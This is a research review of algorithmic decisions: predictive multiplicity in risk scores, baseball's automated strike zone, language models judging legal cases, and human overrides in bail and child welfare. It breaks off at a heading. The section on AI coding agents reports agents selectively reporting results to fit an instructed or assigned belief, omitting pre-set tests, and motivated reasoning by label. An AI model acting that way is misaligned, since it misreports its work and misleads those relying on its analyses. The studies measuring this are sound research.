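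When predictions are this uncertain, equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity and illustrate it with an example that could describe a benefits office. Suppose two yes-or-no facts divide 100 claimants into four groups of 25, and a claim contains an overpayment when exactly one of the facts is true. A formula that adds up points for each fact can get at most three groups right. There are four ways to do this, each wrong about a different group. All four are 75 percent accurate, but no claimant gets the same answer from all of them.

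Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. "Ambiguity" is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, which is 100 percent in the example. This use of the word covers only disagreement between models, not unclear terms or conflicting values. "Discrepancy" is the largest share of predictions that would change if the office switched to a single competing model. It is 50 percent in the example, because any two of the formulas disagree about two groups.

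They then applied both measures to American data on reoffending. In the COMPAS data on new arrests, the best points formula was wrong about 32.7 percent of people, and they counted any formula within one percentage point of that error rate as a competitor. The choice of formula affected the predictions for 44 percent of people, and a single switch between formulas could change the predictions for 17 percent. Across eight datasets, the share of people affected by the choice ranged from 4 to 53 percent. In the data on violent crime, that share was 72.9 percent for African Americans and 37.2 percent for white people, so the predictions for Black defendants depended more on which formula the developers picked.

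Choosing the fairest of the competing models does not always settle which one to use. When Marx and colleagues looked for the model with the smallest racial gap in accuracy on the COMPAS arrest data, they found 102 that were practically tied.

The 44 percent figure is a worst case, because the researchers searched separately for a formula that would change each person's prediction. When they varied the usual settings of a standard method, as a developer might, the two measures fell to 10 and 7 percent. But both measures count only changes in yes-or-no predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives a constructed example in which two models make identical yes-or-no predictions but put the same case's risk at 9.3 and 40.0 percent. A judge who sees the percentage might treat the case very differently depending on which model was used.

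Singh and Castillo found a milder problem in Catalonia. They trained new models on records of people released from prison and kept 78 with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They tested these models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models chosen at random gave the same person the same prediction 91 percent of the time. The researchers calculated that, in the worst case, models that are wrong about a third of the time could agree as little as 55 percent of the time.

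The weights given to the same facts varied considerably across the 78 models, but the results differed mostly for people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, such as allowing only models in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's risk score.

This is reassuring for a prison service worried about replacing one reasonable model with another, but less so for individual prisoners, since about 30 percent of them would still get a different prediction from at least one of the 78 models. A separate search for each person, like the one Marx and colleagues made, might find more such prisoners.

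Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They compared this policy with simple models trained on the same data but without the search for smaller gaps between groups. The policy lowered the false positive rate from an average of 43.0 percent to 27.8 percent but raised the false negative rate from 17.0 to 31.1 percent. Since 29 percent of the people in the test reoffended, for every 1,000 people the policy would wrongly flag about 108 fewer and miss about 41 more reoffenders.

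The policy is therefore an improvement only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio ranging from 2.6 to more than 15, and under nearly all of them the policy would do more harm than good. Someone who gives more weight to the harm of keeping people in prison unnecessarily would reject those estimates. Overall accuracy can't settle the dispute. The policy classifies 71.2 percent of people correctly and the RisCanvi model now in use 71.5 percent, yet the current model misses 84 percent of reoffenders.

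### How baseball redefined the strike

Baseball seems a much easier case, because the question is only where a ball went. A pitch that the batter does not swing at is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, and otherwise it usually counts as a "ball". Before 2026 the rulebook defined the zone as a three-dimensional space over home plate. It ran from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, as he stood ready to swing.

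Umpires called a different zone, as the players' union (MLBPA) reported in its *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*. It was closer to an oval, and it shrank when the pitcher was ahead in the count and grew when he was behind. The league graded umpires against another zone, measured partly from the batter's belt buckle. Umpires called strikes on only 50 to 70 percent of pitches just inside the corners of the proposed machine zone.

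Major League Baseball had to revise the rulebook's strike zone to automate ball and strike calls. Its guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), explains that the league first tested a three-dimensional zone, but curving pitches nicked the edges and the calls seemed inconsistent. With a flat zone at the front of the plate, some slow curveballs that landed in the dirt counted as strikes, "even though no one who watches baseball would agree". The league therefore moved the zone to the middle of the plate. It also changed the height limits several times, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that it lowered the zone after players found it taller than they expected.

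The final strike zone is a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, from 27 percent to 53.5 percent of the batter's standing height. For a six-foot batter, it runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, however much he crouches. The league chose this zone by adjusting the machine's version until its calls looked right to people who knew the game, then made it official. *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), by the umpire-grading site UmpScorecards, calls the system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is".

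Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge an umpire's call. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins. The machine's ruling on a challenge is final, and the umpire's call stands if the cameras fail to track the pitch. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that the machine overturned 5,686 of 10,557 challenged calls in the first season. Players challenge only calls they doubt, so this rate is higher than umpires' overall error rate. According to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026), umpires get about 94 percent of pitches right.

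The same page gives the cameras' margin of error as around one-sixth of an inch, and UmpScorecards notes that the challenge system does not appear to allow for it. If the cameras place a pitch a tenth of an inch outside the zone, the system calls it a ball, although it may have touched the edge. The ruling is more definite than the measurements justify. That is tolerable in a game that needs quick rulings, as long as the errors do not favour either team. A sharp threshold on a rough estimate would be harder to accept if the result were a prison sentence.

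### One open choice or thousands of hidden ones

Defenders of scoring can reply that somebody always had to make these choices. Before the office had a model, each caseworker had her own idea of what counted as income, and nobody could inspect all those ideas. A choice that developers make once and write down is easier to find, criticise and change.

Baseball supports this. The players' union obtained the league's data and showed its members how the new zone would differ from the old one. A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire then approved the system (MLB, 2025). The hospital software supports it too, because replacing one target greatly reduced the bias, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors who each underestimated Black patients' needs would have been much harder.

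But the people who build an algorithm may not make their choices openly. It took outside researchers to expose the problem with the hospital software's target, even though software of that type affected millions of patients. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the maker of COMPAS provides little documentation of how it works. Singh and Castillo add that prisoners and the staff who assess them usually cannot see a risk tool's scoring rule.

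Developers may not know that they have made a choice. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, distinguish choices that developers make deliberately from those they make by convention or arbitrarily. The random seed, a number that determines the chance elements in training, is an example of an arbitrary choice. It can change the prediction about someone, but that person can't dispute the reason for choosing it because there was none. Marx and colleagues want developers to report how many predictions depend on the choice of model, as they already report error rates, and to give the people affected a say in that choice.

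A mistake in a single rule also affects more people. A caseworker who calculates income wrongly harms only the claimants whose files she handles, whereas Robodebt averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and produced false debts throughout Australia. A claimant who disagrees with one caseworker can also hope that the next will decide differently, but a model would apply the same rule to the case again.

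The defenders' reply is therefore strongest when an office publishes its choices and the people affected have some power to change them. Baseball players had a union and four votes on the committee. Anna has neither, but if the office had published a rule that all regular deposits count as income, a welfare charity could have objected before anyone lost a benefit. Under the old system, Anna might have persuaded her caseworker that the money was not hers, but the next person who shopped for a neighbour would have had to make the same argument.

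## Do language models remove ambiguity from rules and evidence?

Before a scoring model can assess Anna's claim, someone has to turn the word "income" into a column of data. A language model can work directly from the benefit rules, her bank statements and a letter about her neighbour, and classify the €300 as income or not, so it might resolve the vague terms that scores leave open. The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments that gave language models and human judges the same cases.

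### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 American federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured in a car accident while her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

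The case comes before a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the judge looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. In some versions the accident happens in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, and in others the states are swapped. The versions also vary in whether the woman or the driver is the more sympathetic person, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer. Two options for each of these three features make eight versions.

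GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges, who each had 50 minutes to decide one version, chose it 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges, so the table combines the versions that differ only in who is more sympathetic.

| Court | Accident | Home of both people | Correct law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
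|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

The judges' low score comes mostly from South Dakota's standard. Ten of the 13 judges who had the Wyoming rule followed it, compared with 22 of the 48 who had the standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer. The legal guide that South Dakota follows lists several connections that matter, including the place of the injury, and says only that the state where both people live is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all there, which may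 have been a proper use of discretion.

Discretion does not explain all the departures. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that went against the expected answer, the judge wrote that the woman and the driver lived in different states. This was true by the time of the trial, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. If only these 14 decisions and the three departures from Wyoming's rule count as errors, the share of cases in which the judges followed the law rises from 52 to 72 percent, still well below GPT-5's.

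The experiment also has a design problem, which Klerman and Spamann recognised. The two courts differ in how strict their law is and in which state it favours. A judge who always preferred the law of the place where the accident happened would seem obedient in Wyoming and disobedient in South Dakota, even if both states had strict rules. The comparison therefore can't show that judges follow rules more closely than standards. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges simply thought the cap was unjust. Judges chose the correct law in 23 of 33 cases when it gave the woman full damages, but in only 9 of 28 when it did not. The sample is too small to be sure of the reason.

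In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the older GPT-4o an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Thirty-one federal judges and 91 law students had already decided the same case. Versions of the case differed in whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the commander seemed sympathetic. GPT-4o and the students mostly followed the earlier ruling and ignored sympathy, while the judges did roughly the opposite. When the ruling supported convicting a sympathetic commander, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges.

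The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which makes its influence hard to defend. But the earlier ruling was not binding, so they were free to depart from it. Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-4o judged better or worse than the professionals, because legal scholars disagree about whether judges should sometimes bend the law to avoid injustice.

### Different answers to the same question

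Newer models did better on the car accident case, though not uniformly. Posner and Saran found that Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 percent of the time and GPT-4o 90 percent. Two other reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, scored 79 and 75 percent. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, which are not reasoning models, scored 50 percent. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

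The type of question matters as well as the model. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 500 harder cases, all of which had split American appeals court judges two to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case, changed the names and set out the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then asked each model 20 times which side should win, with the randomness settings turned down as far as possible. They called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed.

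Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. The o1 model, whose randomness could not be turned down, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. These figures make the models look more erratic than they usually were. A model that gives its less common answer only 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of giving it at least once in 20 tries. Even so, a 5 percent chance of getting the less common answer would matter to a litigant.

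A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently. In one free speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary, and the models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. One might expect this pattern when a question has two defensible answers. The models agreed with the real courts only about half the time, but this is weak evidence that the models were wrong, because the judges themselves had disagreed.

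GPT-4o took both tests and was far steadier on the car accident than on the split decisions. GPT-5's perfect record is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on hundreds of cases that divide appeals judges. The instability figures are also weak evidence about today's models, since all four that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested are at least a generation older than GPT-5.

Rewording a question can cause further disagreement. American judges often try to work out how ordinary people would understand a word in a law or contract. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help, using 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine ways, such as "is he covered?", "is he not covered?" and "do you agree that he is covered?" The models included the tiny GPT-2,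 GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3, but no reasoning models.

All nine wordings led to the same conclusion in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the wordings were double negatives that would confuse people too. But when the researchers left out the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining five still agreed only a third of the time. The researchers point out that a lawyer could try different wordings until the model gave the answer that suited the client.

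GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With the simplest wording and the most favourable way of reading its output, it matched the majority view in 83 percent of disputes, but always answering "covered" would have matched 61 percent. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured paying her, but only 17 percent of people thought she was covered. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions to GPT-5 once, telling it that it was taking part in an experiment, and its decisions stayed the same. That is encouraging, but rewording the instructions once is a much easier test than using nine versions of the question itself.

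### One reading of "landscaping"

Even a reliable language model would be open to some objections. One is what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "ambiguity collapse", in which a model is given a word with several legitimate readings and returns only one, without the debate through which people would normally settle on a meaning. They cite the American insurance case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and whether it covered the trampoline. ChatGPT replied that installing one "can be considered part of landscaping", though other prompts led to the opposite answer.

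Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe several harms that such an answer can do, one of which is hiding alternative interpretations. "Landscaping" might mean making a garden more attractive, looking after its plants, or changing the land in any way. The trampoline probably counts under the last meaning but not the second. Someone who sees only a yes may not realise that the case depends on which meaning is used.

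Another harm is what they call normative smuggling, in which a value judgment passes for a fact. A broad meaning of "landscaping" helps the contractor, while a narrow one helps the insurer. A judge choosing between them might consider who should bear the risk when a policy is unclear. The model's answer looks like a report on how people speak English, so readers can easily miss the choice between the two meanings.

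The third is a shift in who decides what words mean. Judges have to give reasons in public, and higher courts can overturn their rulings. The company that trained the model faces neither constraint, although its training choices affect which meaning the model picks.

*Snell* is a better example of the first two harms than of the third. Newsom published his queries in a separate opinion, where critics could find and attack them, and in a later case he described language models as an "auxiliary" to dictionaries and other tools. The risk of the third harm seems greater when a busy caseworker asks a model whether Anna's deposits are income, copies the answer into a letter, and keeps no record of the question.

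People also routinely settle on one reading, often without much debate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this, and that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. They argue that models differ because they are easy enough to consult about everything, their polished answers seem final, and nobody can appeal against them in the usual way. These are plausible reasons for concern, but the argument is conceptual. The researchers do not measure how often people overlook other readings after using a model, or whether they would have noticed them without it.

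The problem also depends on how an organisation uses the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention a content moderation system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the results differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy as a borderline case. Anna's office could check claims against several paraphrases of its definition of income, which would help it find contested claims that a high-confidence risk score would not reveal.

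This method treats instability in a model's answers as a useful warning, but it works only if the answers vary when a question is open. Under South Dakota's standard, GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 100 runs, although Posner and Saran think a judge could reasonably have decided otherwise. Paraphrasing the standard itself might have produced some disagreement. If it did not, a more consistent model would make it harder to identify the cases that need a person's judgment.

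### Twenty analyses of the same data

Evidence can be as open to interpretation as rules, even on questions that seem purely factual. To study whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a researcher has to choose how to measure immigration, which countries to include and what else to adjust for. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers studied this question with the same survey data and reached conflicting conclusions.

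In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the task to two AI agents, which are language models that can plan an analysis, write and run the code, and report the result. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the study 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts. Their methods varied widely. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' statistical models matched any of those teams' models on all 174 choices the researchers recorded.

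The conclusions varied much less. Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. Most estimates in each of the three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This agreement was more informative than 20 identical runs would have been, because the agents reached it in different ways.

The researchers then told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed some of the agents' methods, but the estimates hardly moved, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be chance. When the researchers directly instructed the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although its estimates stayed broadly the same. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

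Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out the test its conclusion had to pass. Only two of its reports with the instruction cited a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant, compared with half of its reports without the instruction. Someone who checked only the calculations would have missed the omission.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that an assigned belief could be enough by itself. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to study the immigration question and three others: coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent received one of two opposing beliefs and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

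On all four questions, the reported results moved towards the assigned belief. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. In the first round, the two sets of agents got nearly the same results. They then explored different methods and tended to report a result that suited their belief. One agent with an anti-immigration belief took negative first estimates as evidence, while an agent with the opposite belief attributed similar estimates to differences between countries and looked for a way to adjust for them.

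Belief may have mattered here but not for Alizadeh and colleagues because the tasks differed. Their agents weighed many estimates to reach a verdict, whereas the agents here had to pick one result from 100, which makes it easier for a preference to affect the outcome. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is uncertain.

Reviewers could not reliably identify the slanted reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of them, and most of the human experts who checked a sample approved 78 percent of it. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so an organisation that wanted a particular answer could cheaply rerun the analysis until it got that answer in a report that looked respectable.

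Miao and colleagues propose using the same low cost to expose this. They have agents run thousands of analyses from different starting beliefs, discard those with major errors, and see where a reported result falls among the rest. Their "m-value" is twice the share of the remaining analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. For example, if 2 percent give an estimate as low as the reported one or lower, the m-value is 0.04. A low value means that most other defensible analyses would have given a less extreme result, but it does not prove the reported result wrong.

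On the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed the AI review. The middle 95 percent of their estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the usual margin of error around a single estimate. The choice of method therefore created more doubt about the answer than the limited sample of people did. This measure depends on which analyses the AI reviewer accepts, and the reviewer agreed with the majority of human experts on only 28 of 40 analyses.

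Beliefs that nobody assigned to models can also affect how they interpret evidence. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents artificial datasets with the same numbers but different labels. In one task, the agents had to decide whether alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or an unnamed "exposure X" increased the risk of throat cancer. The data contained a real harmful effect under every label. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found harm from alcohol but usually not from the vaccine.

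The agents had chosen different methods. Adjusting for patients' later medical visits and medication made the harm look smaller. Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this adjustment in 66 percent of the vaccine runs and 6 percent of the alcohol runs. It is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for a surprising claim, and alcohol does cause this kind of cancer, but neither point should change which adjustments are correct. Someone who asks what a dataset shows may also not want the model's existing opinion mixed into the answer.

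This tendency varies with the model and the instructions. In two of the three subjects Yang tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached nearly the same conclusions whatever the label. In the third, election fraud, the label had only a limited effect. Clearer instructions reduced the tendency in GLM-5.2 but did not eliminate it. When Yang specified which effect to estimate and pointed out which measurements came after the exposure, the share of vaccine runs that found harm rose from 12 to 46 percent, while the share for alcohol stayed at 100 percent.

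### A consistent answer and a settled question

Consistency is valuable even when a question has more than one defensible answer. Of the 25 judges who considered the South Dakota case with the accident in Kansas, 16 would have awarded the injured woman $750,000 and 9 would have awarded her $250,000. A difference of $500,000 should not depend on which judge is available that day, and a model that always gave the same answer would remove this variation.

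But GPT-4.1 was just as consistent when it misapplied Wyoming's rule in every run. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model's answers are, and comparing different methods, as Alizadeh and colleagues did, can show whether a factual conclusion is robust. Neither can show which meaning of a contested word people should adopt. Such a question is settled, at least for a while, when someone with the authority to decide it chooses an answer that others can challenge.

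Kansas's cap on damages shows how such an answer can change. In 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment, the state's supreme court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. The court had the power to change the law and had to explain why it did so. GPT-5 was right to apply the cap in a case set before that ruling, and the judges who avoided the cap did not change the law by doing so.

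If a language model always counted the neighbour's €300 as Anna's income, the office, a court or the legislature would still have to decide whether the money should count. Running the model another 200 times would not give them a reason to decide either way.

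## Do human overrides make decisions better?

Meehl wanted someone to count how often clinicians were right when they overruled a formula. Researchers have since tried to do this in laboratories, courts, child protection offices and companies. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they compare different things. A caseworker who uses a model may do better than she would alone but worse than the model would alone, so one study could conclude that the model improves her decisions and another that her involvement makes the decisions worse.

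### Better than whom?

The right comparison depends on the choice an office has to make. If the law requires a caseworker to decide, the office needs to know whether she decides better with the model than without it. If the office could use the model alone, it should compare the model's decisions with those the caseworker and model make together. The hardest test is whether the pair does better than either would alone.

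*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that allows all three comparisons. People from the same pool did different tasks with help from an AI that was equally accurate on each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tasks.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
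| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

On the hotel review task, people were 14 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but the AI alone was 4 points more accurate still. On the bird task, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. To put them on one scale, they divided each difference by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size:

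*g* = (average performance of the combination − average performance of the baseline) / standard deviation

A negative *g* means that people with AI did worse than the baseline.

| Baseline | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
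| People, where they beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI, where it beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, such as those about bail or benefits, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance because only 34 results concerned them, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically clear. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments are directly relevant to final authority.

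Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. The arithmetic of Meehl's broken-leg cases also helps explain the pattern, because the rarer a model's mistakes are, the better a person has to be at spotting them. If a model that answers yes-or-no questions is right 95 percent of the time and all mistakes are equally bad, a person's overrides help only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides, which is over ten times its usual error rate.

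Results varied widely between experiments. When people working with an algorithm were compared with the better of the person or the algorithm alone, nearly 98 percent of the variation came from something other than sampling error. Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, but a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth having even if she adds several minor ones. The gain over people working alone may be overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in favour of studies that report such a gain. They found no such signs for the loss relative to the better of the two.

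All 106 experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the systems in them predate current models, and the sizes of the effects may well have changed. If newer models have overtaken people at a task, the last row of the table is the most relevant one. According to Medical Economics, by 2017 chess computers playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. But a caseworker, unlike a chess player, may have information the computer lacks, such as whose money is passing through an account.

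Reviews of medical studies are broadly consistent with this. In 2025 Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, all of which predate today's models. Medical Economics reports that the teams did no better than the AI alone, or than whichever of the clinicians or the AI did better alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence.

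Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found that most reported benefits from clinicians working with AI. This need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' result, since clinicians can do better with AI than without it and still do no better than the AI alone. The studies usually measured performance on short tasks rather than patient outcomes.

People can contribute to a decision without the power to overrule the algorithm. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes an experiment in which Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined clinicians' and language models' diagnoses of written cases. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone. This is good evidence that clinicians know things the models miss, but not that a clinician who sees a model's diagnosis can tell when to reject it.

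### Judges who depart from risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of these judges did better than the algorithm. The simulation of bail in New York compared a model with judges who had never seen its predictions, so it did not test overrides.

To find out why, the researchers collected more facts from the case reports. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct particularly well. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges seem to have picked out the facts that mattered. This explanation is tentative because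 the sample is small.

Overrides widened a racial gap in bail decisions in Kentucky, where a reform gave judges a recommended decision based on a risk score and left them free to reject it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises the economist Alex Albright's findings. Judges overrode the recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which would widen the gap across the state even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. A check on individual judges would miss this second effect.

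Overrides in Virginia are harder to judge. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a risk score that the state introduced for sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time, and the public safety gains that the designers expected did not appear.

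If the only aim is to predict reoffending, leniency towards the young is a mistake, because young people reoffend more. But a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old has a reason to be lenient that the score does not cover. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation involves a similar trade-off. If judges had always followed the tool's advice on whom to keep out of prison, Virginia would have imprisoned fewer people and had slightly more reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also mention that judges departed from the tool's advice towards longer sentences for Black defendants, which is much harder to defend.

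The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court tested the Public Safety Assessment, the points table with nine factors. A judge saw the score in a random selection of cases and followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Across 1,891 cases, showing the judge the score made no significant difference to either kind of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) estimated from the trial data that the points table alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, mostly by being too harsh.

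This is the opposite of the New York result, but the two studies tested different tools. The New York researchers built a machine learning model for the purpose, while the Public Safety Assessment is much cruder. The trial also involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

### Child protection

A software fault at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline made it possible to test whether staff can spot a wrong score. From August 2016, workers deciding which reports to investigate saw a score from 1 to 20 reflecting the risk that a child would later be taken into care or reported again. If the predicted risk of being taken into care was in the top bands, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so some families got the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have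 been.

Workers often compensated for scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those who should have had a higher score and around 30 percent of the rest. After investigators visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the system wrongly indicated that they needed approval to leave a family alone, they still investigated 57 percent of the time.

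The workers could look up each family's records themselves, those records were still correct, and the workers had learned the job before the score existed. Their success is good evidence that people can protect a service from a broken tool if they keep their own access to the data. It is weaker evidence that they could improve on a tool that works, because the model should have had many of the facts they used.

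The tool's effect on racial disparities depends on the comparison. Lee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with those of the algorithm alone and found that the workers' judgment cut the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children from 20 to 9 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool and found no significant change in disparities. Both findings can be true, because workers may have kept the algorithm from widening the gap without making it much smaller than before. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, since workers could also achieve one by overlooking Black children in danger.

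*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a score can help staff who remain free to ignore it. It reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and used no information about the new allegation.

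Afterwards, children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. A broader index of hospital visits linked to abuse and neglect also improved, and chance would produce that result slightly less often. The teams achieved this without investigating more families, by better choosing which ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

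Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate children with high scores more often than before. Many of these children already had open cases, and a long history with the agency does not make a weak allegation serious. With the score, the teams wrote more in their notes about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family, which may help explain how the score helped. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left the teams more time for the new allegation. They cannot rule out that seeing any score at all reminded people to consider the history.

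The score may also have reduced bias. Without it, teams investigated Black children with low predicted risk far more often than other children with similar risk. This gap disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23.

The trial shows that these teams did better with the score than without it. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That is less certain, because the county could not legally let an algorithm decide, so the estimate relies on modelling.

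### Managers and recruiters

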